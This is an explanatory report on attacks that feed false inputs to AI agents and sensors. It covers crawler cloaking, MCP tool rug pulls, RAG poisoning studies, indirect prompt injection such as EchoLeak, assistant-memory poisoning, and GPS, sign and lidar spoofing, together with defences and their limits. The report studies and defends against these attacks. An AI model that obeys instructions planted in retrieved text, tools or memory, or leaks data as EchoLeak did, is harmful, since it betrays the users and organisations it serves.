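A site can send a model different text from what a person sees when checking the same page, even if both open it in the same second. When a program requests a page, it sends a line of text called the User-Agent, which names the program, and the site can vary its response based on that name. *A Whole New World* (2025) describes the older form of this practice, cloaking, in which sites give search engines one page and people another. A person who clicked on a search result at least saw the real page, but the user of an AI agent often sees only the agent's answer.

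In October 2025, the security firm SPLX built its own test sites to demonstrate that a website can recognise AI crawlers and serve them altered content. The Hacker News (2025) described the method as a trivial check of the User-Agent for the ChatGPT and Perplexity crawlers.

In 2026, Time magazine began converting its web pages into plain text versions for AI systems, with advertisements that readers of the ordinary pages do not see. MarTech's *Time's AI-only ads may be marketing's next frontier* reports that The Register replicated this finding with simulated crawlers. The first buyers included Ally Bank and the Project Management Institute, according to Digiday's *Time has started serving ads to AI agents*. The advertisements are questions and answers about the brand, labelled "sponsored content". Jonah Goodhart, whose company Mobian produces them, told Digiday that influencing an AI agent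 may matter more than influencing a person, because the agent talks to so many people. Time discussed the practice openly. It is unclear how much weight language models give to such text.

Tests of this kind are easy to misread. API Evangelist (2026) first examined Time's pages with curl, a command-line program, and concluded that the site blocked three AI crawlers. It then sent the same crawlers' names from a Python program, and the site returned the page and its advertisements for all three. The site was reacting to something about the program other than the crawler name.

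In *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, Chen, Chen and Karray (2026) measured the practice on 4,705 popular sites in October 2026. Their software requested each page as a normal browser and under the names of various AI systems, within a minute or two. It also made several browser requests to measure how much the page changes by itself. These repeat requests were essential because a simple comparison of two copies flagged about 8% of sites as treating AI systems differently, but flagged 7% even when both copies went to the same browser.

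With the correction, sites refused a visitor calling itself ChatGPT's page fetcher 21% of the time and altered the content 5% of the time. More than half of the alterations probably had little to do with AI, since sites also altered the content for an unknown bot about 3% of the time. Only four sites served text that was addressed to AI systems and not sent to browsers. Three served notes or documentation for AI readers, and the fourth, a major news publisher, served a bank's sponsored text, which matches the reports about Time. The true number may be higher, because a site could reserve its altered pages for requests from an AI company's own network addresses, which the researchers could not use.

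Most of the refusals were aimed at impostors. Anthropic's real fetcher received 77% of the tested pages that sites had refused to the researchers' imitation of it. Alterations were rarer but could change a model's answers. Chen and colleagues gave six language models both versions of the altered pages. Where the AI version had lost text, the share of pages with materially different answers was 61 to 78 percentage points higher than it was for two ordinary browser copies.

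An operator can use the same method at runtime by fetching important pages a second time as an ordinary browser and flagging text that appears only in the AI system's copy.

### Tools that change after approval

Agents also rely on tools made by other companies. Many connect to them through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface that Anthropic introduced in late 2024. Each tool comes with a written description, which the model reads to decide when and how to use it. The description is therefore also an input, and it can contain hidden instructions.

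Suppose the flood service approves a translation tool in April with the description "translates text into Spanish". In May the provider adds a sentence telling the model to include the residents' phone numbers with each request. The tool's name stays the same, so the approval still applies. Security researchers call this a rug pull. In an article by Mello, the security researcher Nasser Ali Alzahrani says the approval then "references a definition that no longer exists". *ETDI* (2025) attributes the problem to ordinary MCP software, which typically does not recheck the full description at each use or ask for new approval if the tool's name stays the same. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to the protocol, adds that users get no alert when a definition changes.

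The code editor Cursor had a flaw of this kind in 2025, listed as CVE-2025-54136. Practical DevSecOps' *What is a Rug Pull Attack in MCP?* explains that Cursor asked the user to approve an entry in a configuration file once, then ran whatever command the entry contained each time the user opened the project. As of April 2026, though, the security vendor PolicyLayer knew of no publicly named victim of a changed MCP tool definition.

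Changes to published tools are common. In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) examined all 21,643 servers (programs that offer one or more tools) in the public MCP registry. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one published version, 40.6% had changed their description or the destination behind a name without changing any identifier. A smaller group of 370 had moved to a different host under the same name. Kraishan considers most of these moves routine, but neither the registry nor the user's software can distinguish them from a takeover. A scan of the code behind 14,353 servers found no obvious malicious instructions in tool descriptions, though it could have missed disguised ones.

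Auditors who recheck only the servers that have changed most often would miss most new changes. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026) tracked a server registry for 89 days and found that about 3.3% of descriptions changed within 30 days. Rechecking the 5% of servers with the most past changes would have caught only about 10% of the servers whose descriptions changed next, partly because many of the servers that changed were new. The study covers registry entries, which don't contain tool definitions, so the text that the model reads could change more or less often.

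### What a hash proves

A cryptographic hash function, such as SHA-256, turns a file of any size into a short string. Changing one byte changes the string, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same one. If the validator records the hash *h* of the file it checked, the system can later accept a file *x* only if

*H*(*x*) = *h*

A matching hash proves only that the file is identical to the one the validator saw, so an image that an attacker replaced before the maintainer computed the hash will always pass the check.

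Carlini and colleagues asked the maintainers of the datasets they studied to publish hashes, and the maintainers of six did so: CC3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M, LAION-2B-en, LAION-2B-multi and LAION-1B-nolang. The researchers also added a hash check to the most popular download tool. Three large datasets released after the first version of their paper still had no hashes. Published hashes also help only if the download script checks them. Two older face-image datasets already had hashes, but for each, only one of the six most popular download scripts verified the images.

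The main cost is that a hash treats a harmless edit and an attack the same way. Websites resize images, compress them again or replace them with sharper versions. Carlini and colleagues had the original files of CC3M from 2018 and downloaded the images again in 2023:

| CC3M images | Number |
|---|---|
| In the original dataset | 3.3 million |
| Still online in 2023 | 2.9 million |
| Still online with a matching hash | 1.1 million |

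A strict check would therefore have rejected 62% of the live images (1.8 million), although the researchers found no attack on this dataset. Checking with a perceptual hash, which stays the same when an image changes only slightly, would keep more. But an attacker can design a poisoned image to match a perceptual hash, so the researchers don't consider it a real defence.

Hashes work best for things that should not change without notice. Practical DevSecOps recommends recording the hash of each approved MCP server and asking the user to approve a tool again when its description, command or abilities change. This would expose the new sentence in the translation tool's description, but not a change to a program on the provider's computer that leaves the description the same. *MCP-38* lists that kind of change as a separate form of the attack.

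### What a signature proves

A hash doesn't help with a bulletin that the authority has just written, because the service has no earlier copy to compare it with. The authority can instead sign each bulletin digitally with a secret key, and the service can verify the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature proves that someone with the secret key signed exactly this text, so the check would fail if an outsider edited the bulletin on its way to the service.

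A valid signature does not make the text true. If an intruder uses an employee's account to add a false sentence before the authority's server signs the bulletin, the signature will still be valid. A signed reading from the gauge that a technician mounted 0.9 metres too high is still 0.9 metres too low. The signature on an old bulletin also stays valid after the river has risen.

The certificate behind a secure web connection proves only that the server controls the domain name. Carlini and colleagues obtained certificates for the expired domains they bought. If the water authority let an old domain lapse, a stranger could register it and get a certificate too, and a rule that accepts bulletins from that address would accept the stranger's pages.

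### Keeping a copy

The flood service could close the gap between check and use by saving the bulletin at 6:00, running the validator on the saved copy and giving the model that same copy at 6:20. The service would also still have the copy if the site later changed the page or blocked its access.

Cost, privacy and copyright often rule out a shared copy of an image dataset. Publishers are also cutting off some existing archives. Macquarie University's *News sites are locking out the Internet Archive to stop AI crawling* (2026) reports that The Guardian, The New York Times and other large outlets have confirmed they are ending the Internet Archive's access to their content.

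A copy also preserves whatever was on the page at the time, as the Wikipedia snapshots show. Carlini and colleagues suggest that Wikipedia could snapshot its articles in random order over 24 hours. Vandalism lasts 2.5 hours on average, so a single malicious edit would have only about a 10% chance (2.5/24) of being live when its article is copied. Wikipedia could also hold each snapshot for a day and apply the corrections that trusted editors make in that time. The researchers estimate that editors would catch 90% of vandalism in a day, compared with 50% in five minutes. A day's delay would not work for a flood bulletin, which people need sooner.

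### Checking again, or checking and acting in one step

When the data must be current, the system can repeat the check just before it acts, as the modified browser agent does. This shows that the page looked unchanged at the time of the check. The remaining 0.13 seconds between the check and the action are hard to exploit because an attacker cannot see when the model will finish planning, but a page that changes often may still change by chance in that time.

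Lilienthal and Hong describe their fused tools as a single step, but 0.07 seconds still passed between the two calls inside them. The gap can be removed completely only if the system that holds the data does both the checking and the acting. For example, a shop's server can accept an order only if the price is at most $600. If the server is honest, an accepted order proves that the price was within that limit when the order went through.

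Browsers offer no general equivalent for a click, but Jiang and colleagues propose one. The agent would submit an action with a condition, such as a hash of the relevant part of the page. The browser would carry out the action only if the condition still held, and would otherwise prompt the agent to check the page again. This would prevent an attacker from placing a pop-up where the agent is about to click, but the shop's server would still have to check the price.

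## Text planted in documents, memory and training feeds

A hash or a saved copy protects text that someone has already checked, but many AI systems accept new text all day. A company's assistant reads incoming email, a support chatbot searches a wiki that any employee can edit, and a spam filter learns from the messages that users report. If an intruder writes a false bulletin in July, the tests that the flood-warning team ran in April could not have included it.

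### How a passage reaches the model

Many of these systems use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program looks up passages and a language model answers from them. In the flood service, this takes four steps:

1. A program splits each bulletin into passages of, say, 100 words.
2. An encoder, which is a neural network, turns each passage into a vector (a list of numbers). Texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. This step is called embedding.
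3. When a question arrives, the encoder turns it into a vector too. The program scores every passage against the question and keeps the *k* passages with the highest scores, often five.
4. The program inserts those passages into the model's prompt, together with the question and an instruction to answer from them.

A common score is the dot product, which multiplies the matching numbers in two vectors and adds up the results:

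*s*(*Q*, *T*) = *q*₁*t*₁ + *q*₂*t*₂ + … + *q*ₙ*t*ₙ

Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. If the question "Will the dam release water tonight?" has the vector (0.8, 0.6), a bulletin about the dam with the vector (0.6, 0.8) scores 0.96 and ranks above a bulletin about a road closure with the vector (1, 0), which scores 0.8.

The score measures how closely a passage matches the question, and a false bulletin about the dam can match as closely as a true one. The false bulletin becomes searchable as soon as the program has embedded it, without retraining.

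### The two conditions for a planted passage

To work, a planted passage must rank among the top *k* passages for the question and lead the model to give the attacker's answer. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) calls these the retrieval condition and the generation condition.

The researchers built each planted text by joining a copy of the target question to a passage of about 30 words, written by GPT-4, that stated a wrong answer as fact. The copied question scores well in retrieval because it closely matches what a user will ask. This version of the attack requires no access to the stored texts, the retriever or the model that answers.

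Researchers chose 100 factual questions from each of three standard collections and planted five texts per question. For the Natural Questions collection, the store held 2,681,468 genuine Wikipedia passages, and Google's PaLM 2 model gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the questions. For the other two collections, the rate was 99% with a store of 5.2 million passages and 91% with one of 8.8 million. A large store offers little protection because a planted text has to outrank only the few passages closest to the question.

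Each part of the planted text worked less well alone. On Natural Questions, copies of the question filled all five places in the prompt but produced the attacker's answer only 3% of the time. The false statements alone filled about half of the places and produced that answer 69% of the time.

These success rates come from an easy case for the attacker. The researchers planted five passages and the system retrieved five, so the model usually received no genuine ones. The result shows that a model will repeat false passages when it is given nothing else, but not how it responds when it receives true passages as well.

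### Tests with a single planted passage

*CorruptRAG*, from *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), plants only one text per question. In *Architecture Matters* (2026), Korn tested a version of it on 921 questions from the Natural Questions dataset, using the newer model GPT-5-mini. Korn kept only questions for which an ordinary search returned at least one passage with the right answer in its top ten results, so the basic system always had some true evidence.

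Korn compared two kinds of planted passage. The plain kind states the wrong answer in the style of an encyclopedia. The crafted kind, taken from *CorruptRAG*, begins with the target question and also says that many sources are outdated and that the latest data confirm the wrong answer. Four systems read the passages in different ways:

| System | How it reads | Correct with no attack | Fooled by a plain passage | Fooled by a crafted passage |
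|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic retrieval | Ten passages in one prompt | 92.0% | 49.3% | 81.9% |
| Agentic retrieval | The model decides what to search for and when to stop | 92.4% | 14.9% | 43.8% |
| Debate | Ten copies of the model read one passage each, then discuss | 56.6% | 44.7% | 45.5% |
| Recursive reading | The model writes code to search about 2,600 passages | 91.5% | 16.1% | 24.4% |

The last two columns cover only questions that the system answered correctly without an attack and for which it retrieved the planted passage.

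The two conditions help explain the gap between the plain and crafted passages. The chance of success is roughly the chance that the system retrieves the passage multiplied by the chance that the passage then changes the answer. In basic retrieval, the plain passage reached the prompt for about 61.5% of questions and, once there, had a 49.3% chance of changing the answer, which gives a success rate of about 30%. The crafted passage reached the prompt almost every time. Being retrieved that often would alone have raised the plain passage's success rate to about 49%, and the crafted passage's more persuasive wording accounts for the rest of the rise, to 82%. For three of the four systems, Korn's own breakdown also attributes most of the gain to wording.

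Recursive reading did best, but Korn could not tell whether this was because the model compared passages more carefully or because thousands of genuine passages outnumbered the false one. The attacker in these tests did not adapt the text to any particular system. The questions also concerned facts from Wikipedia, which the model may have known already. The model would not already know about tonight's dam release, so the flood service could be easier to fool.

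### Retrieved text that the model obeys

A planted passage can also contain an instruction. The model receives the operator's rules, the user's question and the retrieved text as one sequence of words, and it may follow instructions from any part of it. When the instruction comes from a document, email or web page, the attack is called indirect prompt injection. A false statement about the dam can make the model's answers about it wrong, but an injected instruction could make an agent send the residents' phone numbers to a stranger.

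The best-known case is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search an employee's emails and files. The security firm Aim Labs found it in January 2025. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reports that an outsider only had to send an employee an email with disguised instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, the assistant could retrieve that email along with internal documents and place confidential information in its answer. The employee's software would then send the information to the attacker without the employee clicking anything. Microsoft had a classifier to detect such emails, but the email read like an ordinary business request and passed.

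Microsoft fixed the EchoLeak flaw in Copilot on its servers in May 2025, and Aim Labs made it public on 11 June. According to Aim Labs' *EchoLeak* page, the attack could have leaked anything in Copilot's context, including chat history and retrieved files, but Microsoft confirmed that no customers were affected. EchoLeak is evidence that the route worked in a widely used product, though no theft is known.

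*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.2 billion addresses on the public web and confirmed 15,300 injections on 11,700 pages, or about one affected page per 100,000 addresses. A few templates accounted for most of the injections. About 70% of the injections were in parts of the page that a browser does not display, such as comments and metadata. Many were defensive, such as those meant to protect a site's content or detect AI crawlers.

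Google searched Common Crawl, a public archive that adds two to three billion pages a month, for phrases typical of injections. Its Gemini model then classified the matches, and people reviewed the results. Most of the genuine injections were pranks, advice to AI systems on how to summarise a page, or attempts to promote a business or keep AI agents away. A small number aimed to steal data or delete a user's files, and most of those looked like experiments. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google did not publish the underlying counts. The search would have missed injections with unusual wording, and the archive leaves out most social media.

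Later reports describe attempts with clearer criminal aims. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, July 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to push AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, October 2026) describes emails found by another security company, Barracuda, that were designed to manipulate both people and their AI assistants.

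In 5,200 trials with 13 models, Khodayari and colleagues found that the models obeyed this text at most 8% of the time. Smaller models that received the page as plain text obeyed most often. Models obeyed less often when the input preserved the page's structure, which helps them distinguish a hidden comment from the main article.

A low success rate can still matter because an attacker can try many times. If an assistant obeyed 1% of hostile emails and the attempts were independent, the chance that at least one of 200 emails succeeded would be 1 − 0.99<sup>200</sup>, or about 87%. Real attempts are not independent, since a model that ignores one email will probably ignore an identical one, but an attacker can vary the wording.

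### Instructions saved in an assistant's memory

An injected instruction usually loses its effect when the conversation ends, but many assistants save notes about a user and add them to later conversations. Someone who gets a false note into this memory can influence answers weeks later.

Microsoft (2026) reported in February that companies were planting text in AI assistants' memory to promote themselves. Some websites have a "Summarize with AI" button that opens the visitor's assistant with a pre-filled prompt to summarize the page and remember the company as a trusted source. Over 60 days, Microsoft examined AI-related links in email traffic and found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies. All were real businesses, in fields including health, finance and law. Free software generates the buttons, so a website owner needs little skill to add one.

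The researchers counted prompts but did not report how many people clicked on the links, how many assistants saved the note or whether any later recommendation changed. Microsoft's story of a finance chief who signs a large contract on poisoned advice is invented. The prompts' effect varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases Microsoft could no longer reproduce behaviour previously reported in Copilot.

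This route is hard to block with defences that treat user input as trusted and outside text as untrusted, because the prompt arrives through the user's own account, as if the user had typed it. An assistant could show the proposed note and ask for confirmation before saving it, though this would interrupt the user each time. Microsoft advises users to review their saved memories and delete any they don't recognise. It also suggests that security teams look for links to AI assistants that contain words such as "remember" or "trusted source". That search would miss prompts worded differently and flag harmless links that use the same words.

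### Models retrained on live data

Some models learn continually from what users do. Suppose the flood service asks residents after each storm whether water reached their street, and retrains its forecast model on their answers. For storms that bring the river to a certain level, 30 of 40 residents have reported water, so the model estimates a 75% chance of flooding, which is above the 60% at which the service sends a warning.

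An attacker with fake accounts now adds 11 reports of dry streets. The share falls to 30 out of 51, or 59%, and the service would issue no warning the next time the river reached that level. The effect would be less direct in a real model, which would combine many features, but each false report is a valid answer in the right format. As with Meta's retrained models, a test on held-out data from the same source would not reveal the problem.

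In 2018, Elie Bursztein, who led Google's anti-abuse research, described how groups of spammers had repeatedly tried to mislead Gmail's spam filter by reporting large amounts of spam as legitimate mail. His account does not show that the filter became worse.

The flood team could accept only one report per verified address, which would make the attack harder. It could also test each new model on past storms whose outcomes its own staff confirmed, and keep the previous model in case the new one does worse. Confirmed outcomes are fewer and arrive later, so the model would adapt more slowly to real changes in the river. Recovery is also harder than with a retrieval store, where deleting a false bulletin removes it from the next search. A trained model retains the effect of false reports until the team restores an older version or retrains it.

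### One false bulletin among five

Suppose the language model must determine whether the dam will release water tonight, and the store returns five bulletins. Four correctly give 8 p.m. as the start time. The fifth, planted by an intruder, is a false notice that the authority has cancelled the release.

In basic retrieval, the model reads all five bulletins together. Zou and colleagues ran a similar test on Natural Questions, varying how many of the five retrieved passages were planted. Under a majority rule, the program instead gives the model one bulletin at a time, collects five answers and uses the most common one. The table assumes that the model, given a single bulletin, repeats what it says.

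| False passages among five | Attacker's answer when the model reads all five together | Result of a majority rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | True answer, 4 to 1 |
| 2 | 76% | True answer, 3 to 2 |
| 3 | 84% | False answer, 3 to 2 |
| 4 | 90% | False answer, 4 to 1 |
| 5 | 100% | False answer, 5 to 0 |

The percentages are only a rough guide to the flood service, because they come from an older model and the genuine passages did not always contain the right answer. With one false bulletin, the majority rule gives the correct answer however persuasive the wording. Even if the bulletin claims that all other sources are outdated, the other four answers don't change, because the model produces each of them without seeing that claim.

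An attacker who plants three copies can fill three of the five places and win the vote. The majority rule then gives the wrong answer every time, whereas the model in the experiment still avoided the attacker's answer in 16% of cases when it read everything together.

Deleting exact duplicates would reduce the three copies to one. But an attacker can reword each copy, and Zou and colleagues found that a duplicate filter did not lower their attack's success. The service could instead give each author one vote. If all three false bulletins came from one stolen account and two other employees wrote the true ones, the true bulletins would win two to one. That defense fails if the intruder controls the authority's publishing system and can post under any name. A reading from a gauge just below the dam would then be better evidence than another bulletin, because it reaches the service by a different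 route.

A majority rule can also suppress real news. If the authority does cancel the release at 5 p.m., the service will reject the first bulletin to report this because four older ones contradict it. The service could give newer bulletins more weight, but then an attacker would only need to post last. The crafted passages in Korn's test relied on a similar preference for newer information by presenting the false answer as the latest update.

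Comparing sources separately can also leave questions unanswered and take a lot of computing time. Korn's debate system, which gave each passage to its own copy of the model, failed to give a definite answer to 41.4% of questions even without an attack. Korn required only one of the ten passages to contain the right answer, so many copies may have had nothing useful to read. Differences from the original debate design may also explain some of the missing answers. The system used 259 of the study's 359 hours of computing time (72%), partly because it ran the copies one after another.

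### Limits on who can write, and labels for outside text

According to *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), defences can control what enters the store, filter what the search returns, limit a passage's influence on the answer, or restrict who has access to which documents.

The simplest control is to limit who can write to the store. The flood service could accept bulletins only from named employees of the water authority. This would keep out strangers, but not someone with an employee's password. The service would also lose reports from residents who can see the water rising. Similarly, Aim Labs notes that an organisation can set Copilot to ignore email from outside, which blocks the entry point for an attack like EchoLeak. But employees could then no longer ask Copilot to summarise a customer's complaint.

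A less drastic approach is to admit outside text and label its source. Reddy and Gujral recommend marking external content in the prompt, telling the model never to follow commands inside those marks, and keeping such content apart from internal documents. They acknowledge that the assistant might then ignore some relevant information. Khodayari and colleagues measured lower compliance when pages were structured, which suggests that such cues help. But the model still has to interpret the label correctly, so labels make it less likely to obey planted commands without ruling it out. A bulletin sent from a stolen employee account would also carry a trusted label.

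### Filters for suspicious text

Zou and colleagues tested their attack against several filters that try to recognise a planted passage by its features. In one, a language model rewrote each user's question before the search so that copies of the original question would match less well. The attack's success rate fell from 97% to 87% on Natural Questions, from 99% to 93% on the second collection and from 91% to 79% on the third. This defence needs an extra language model call for every question.

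They also tried filtering by perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text appears to a language model. Random characters have high perplexity, but GPT-4 had written most of the planted text, which was about as fluent as the genuine passages. A threshold strict enough to catch most planted texts would also have rejected a large share of the clean ones.

Filters for injected instructions also raise false alarms. Google found that most of the pages matching its search phrases were articles and teaching material about prompt injection. A flood service that blocked any text telling the reader to ignore earlier information would reject a genuine bulletin such as "Please ignore the previous notice; the bridge is now closed."

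Filters generally perform worse against attackers who know about them and adapt their text to get through. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes that indirect prompt injection is not a technical problem "you 'solve' and move on".

### Keeping retrieved text from choosing actions

Another approach is to assume that some hostile text will reach the model and to limit the harm it can do. CaMeL, a design published in 2025 by researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, divides the work between two language models. One receives the user's request but no outside text, and writes a short program to carry it out. The other extracts information from the outside text but cannot use tools. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of information came from, and checks each action against a set of rules before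 carrying it out.

For the flood service, the program might get the forecast, stop if the probability is 60% or lower, and otherwise summarise the bulletins and text the summary to every number in the residents' register. If a bulletin contains an instruction to send the register to another address, the program won't follow it, because it has no such step. The rules could also forbid the software from sending internal data to outsiders, the kind of transfer that EchoLeak exploited.

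This makes the system less flexible. A user might reasonably ask an agent to read the authority's latest bulletin and do whatever it recommends, a task in which outside text is meant to determine the action. The system would have to refuse, ask the user to approve each step, or follow only those recommendations that match a list of actions chosen in advance.

The separation also does not test whether a bulletin is true. If the planted bulletin says the authority has cancelled the dam release, the second model can include that claim in its summary. The service would then send the warning to the right people at the right time, but with false information about the dam.

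## False signals from sensors and data feeds

When bulletins about the dam conflict, a gauge below it can show which is correct, but only if the gauge's reading is accurate. An attacker can falsify that reading without touching any software. If someone moves gauge 7's pressure sensor from the river to a bucket of water, the gauge correctly measures the water in the bucket, signs the low reading with its real key and sends it along the usual path, so the reading passes the signature and format checks.

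The April staging test could not have covered this attack because the team replayed archived readings, which bypassed the sensors. Simulated signals are also limited, because they include only the situations an engineer thought of.

### How counterfeit signals shift a position

Satellite navigation depends on timing. Each satellite broadcasts its orbit and the time at which it sent the signal. The receiver multiplies the signal's travel time by the speed of light to get a distance, but its own cheap clock is slightly wrong, so every distance contains the same extra error:

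measured distance = true distance + (speed of light × clock error)

There are four unknowns, three for the position and one for the clock, so the receiver needs at least four satellites.

*She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore* (Raymaker, Von Brock et al., 2026) points out that civilian GPS signals typically have no encryption or authentication. A transmitter on land or in an aircraft can therefore override them with stronger counterfeits. Light travels about 300 metres in a microsecond, so a counterfeit that arrives one microsecond late makes its satellite seem 300 metres farther away. An attacker can choose a separate delay for each satellite so that all the distances match a false position. If every delay is the same, the receiver treats it as an error in its own clock and reports the correct position but the wrong time.

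Jamming is cruder than spoofing: it blocks the real signals with noise, so the receiver reports no position. A completeness rule would catch the missing position but not a spoofed one, which is complete, plausible and up to date.

Pilots usually notice jamming at once but can take longer to detect spoofing, according to *Global Navigation Satellite System Outage and Alterations* (2026), a bulletin from EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency. No cockpit alert distinguishes the two. Terrain warning systems, which use the position, have issued false pull-up warnings, and in some cases the aircraft climbed steeply without coordination with air traffic control. A false time can disrupt fuel calculations or cause the aircraft to discard messages from controllers. The position may also stay wrong after the aircraft has left the affected area.

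IFALPA, the international pilots' federation, warned in *GNSS Radio Frequency Interference and Signal Manipulation* (2026) that interference with global navigation satellite systems (GNSS), such as GPS and Galileo, was affecting equipment that nobody had previously recognised as dependent on them. Engineers are unlikely to test for a dependency they don't know about.

### How common spoofing is in aviation and shipping

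Airline reports of spoofing rose by 193% between 2023 and 2025, and reports of jamming by 67%, according to the industry body IATA (2026). Some of the rise in reports could be because crews have learned to recognise the problem.

EconoTimes' *GPS Interference Raises Civilian Flight Risks as Spectrum Contest Grows* cites a report by the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency, that recorded 36,253 interference events from January 2023 to September 2024, including 10,497 cases of spoofing. A separate workgroup estimated that about 41,000 flights encountered spoofed signals in one month of 2024. The datasets differ, and one counts events while the other counts flights, but the gap suggests that most affected flights are missing from the official count.

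Large ships broadcast their location through the Automatic Identification System (AIS), which takes it from the ship's satellite receiver. If that receiver gives a false position, nearby ships and monitoring services receive it too, as would any model that predicts arrival times or port traffic from AIS data.

In March 2026, during the US and Israel's war with Iran, the Joint Maritime Information Center (JMIC), which advises merchant ships, counted more than 600 disruptions to satellite navigation in 24 hours around the Strait of Hormuz. gCaptain reported that they affected hundreds of vessels. JMIC's own counts of passing ships came from AIS, the system ships use to broadcast their positions, and JMIC (2026) warned that these counts might miss vessels affected by the interference. By early May, JMIC described the interference as sporadic and below its March level, but in its August update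 it said the interference was still recurring.

Raymaker and colleagues looked for spoofing in the AIS records of more than 367,000 vessels from late November 2024 to early February 2025. Their program predicts each ship's next position by assuming constant speed and direction. It flags any report that puts the ship more than 5 km from the prediction, on land, or moving faster than 60 knots. If it flags at least 70% of a ship's reports over 30 minutes, it records an episode. It then looks for places where many ships' episodes overlap, because a regional transmitter affects every receiver in range, while a broken transponder affects only one ship.

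The search found 31 zones, at least 22 of them with strong evidence of spoofing. Thirteen matched incidents that others had documented. In 22 busy ports with no reported spoofing, the program flagged a median of less than 0.1% of vessels, so heavy traffic alone does not seem to trigger flags. One zone was in the Red Sea near Sudan, where the container ship *MSC Antonia* ran aground in May 2025 after a spoofing incident and stayed stuck for more than five weeks. The January data already showed the same false pattern in that zone.

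These figures are a lower bound, because the method misses shifts under 5 km, episodes shorter than 30 minutes and attacks on a single ship. Like the flood service's rule against large jumps, the method can also miss a slow drift, because the program bases each prediction on the earlier false reports. If a ship reports every three minutes and a spoofer moves its apparent position by an extra 200 metres each time, the ship appears 20 km from its true position after five hours.

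### What Galileo's signature proves

Galileo, the European Union's satellite navigation system, has offered a way to authenticate its messages, called Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA), since 24 July 2025 (European Commission, 2025). The satellite sends a short code computed with a secret key and releases the key only later. A forger could then use the key to compute a valid code, but a receiver whose clock is roughly right will no longer accept it.

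Galileo's authentication code covers the navigation message, as EUSPA's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication adds another layer of protection* explains. This message contains the data a receiver needs to locate the satellites. A valid code shows that the data came from Galileo unaltered, so a spoofer who invents an orbit will fail the check.

But the receiver computes its position from the message and the signal's arrival time, and the code does not authenticate the arrival time. An attacker can record genuine signals in one place and rebroadcast them a moment later in another. The codes may still be valid, but receivers near the rebroadcast will compute the position of the antenna that recorded the signals. IALA, the international organisation for marine navigation aids, notes that OSNMA makes spoofing easier to detect but does not prevent it or protect against jamming.

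The benefit also depends on the receiver, which must support OSNMA. Many receivers combine Galileo with GPS, whose navigation data OSNMA does not yet authenticate. EUSPA's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026) lists authentication of that data among future additions to the service. Until it is added, an attacker can jam Galileo and, if the receiver falls back on GPS alone, counterfeit the GPS message without having to defeat OSNMA.

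### Altered signs in front of real cars

A camera can also accurately record a scene that someone has altered. Researchers have designed stickers that make a sign-recognition model miss a stop sign, and posters that make it detect a sign where there is none. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that altered speed-limit signs consistently fooled a commercial car in real driving conditions.

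Later tests suggest that such results do not carry over easily from one car to another. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tried three published methods for hiding signs on four recent car models from popular brands. Because the cars' software is secret, they designed the stickers against two public AI models and hoped they would also work on the cars. They tested stop signs and 25 mph signs in a rooftop car park, at 5 mph in bright sunshine, with three runs for each combination.

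| Result | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Average in the original papers, on models other than those used for the design | 51.6% |
| Average on the four commercial cars | 6.67% |

Of 30 combinations of car, sign, attack method and public model, 28 failed every time. The other two, both against the same car's stop-sign detector, worked in all three runs. Poor copies of the original methods probably do not explain the failures, because when Wang and colleagues repeated the original laboratory tests, their versions hid signs about as often as the published ones, or more often.

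One likely reason for the difference is that some cars keep detected signs in memory, while laboratory studies usually score a model on separate video frames and average the results. Three of the four cars kept a sign in memory after detecting it for one second. When the researchers hid the sign for a minute and then drove past the spot, those cars still treated it as present.

If a car remembers the signs it has detected, an attacker who wants to hide a sign has to succeed at every moment when the car might detect it. Suppose there are 10 such moments, each independent, and a sticker hides the sign with a probability of 90% at each. The chance of hiding it every time is 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 35%. The same memory helps an attacker who uses a false sign, because the car needs to detect it only once. If the false sign has a 10% chance of fooling the car at each moment, the chance that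 it works at least once is 1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 65%. Successive views of a real sign are similar and not independent, so these figures are only illustrative, but memory still makes hiding a sign harder and faking one easier. When Wang and colleagues rescored earlier hiding attacks to account for this memory, some success rates of 50–90% fell to 6.6% or less.

Memory can't be the whole explanation, because the one car without it resisted every sticker and the car that two methods fooled had it. Each commercial model may respond to different visual details from the public models the attackers practised on. The slow speed may also matter, since a car at 5 mph has more time to detect a sign than one at 40 mph. The tests are good evidence that these stickers are not a general threat to current cars, but two methods fooled one car every time.

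A car could compare each sign with a map of known signs. This would flag a poster in an odd place, but also a genuine temporary speed limit at roadworks.

### False echoes in laser ranging

Many self-driving cars also measure distance with lidar, a sensor that sends out pulses of laser light and times their echoes. The distance is half the travel time multiplied by the speed of light:

*d* = *ct* / 2

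A light pulse reflected from a wall 30 metres away returns to the sensor about 200 nanoseconds after it was sent. If an attacker fires a matching pulse into the sensor after 100 nanoseconds, and the sensor accepts it as the echo, the wall seems to be 15 metres away, even though the sensor has calculated the distance correctly from the pulse it received. Wang and colleagues cite earlier research on spoofing and jamming lidar, radar and cameras, but their own tests cover only signs.

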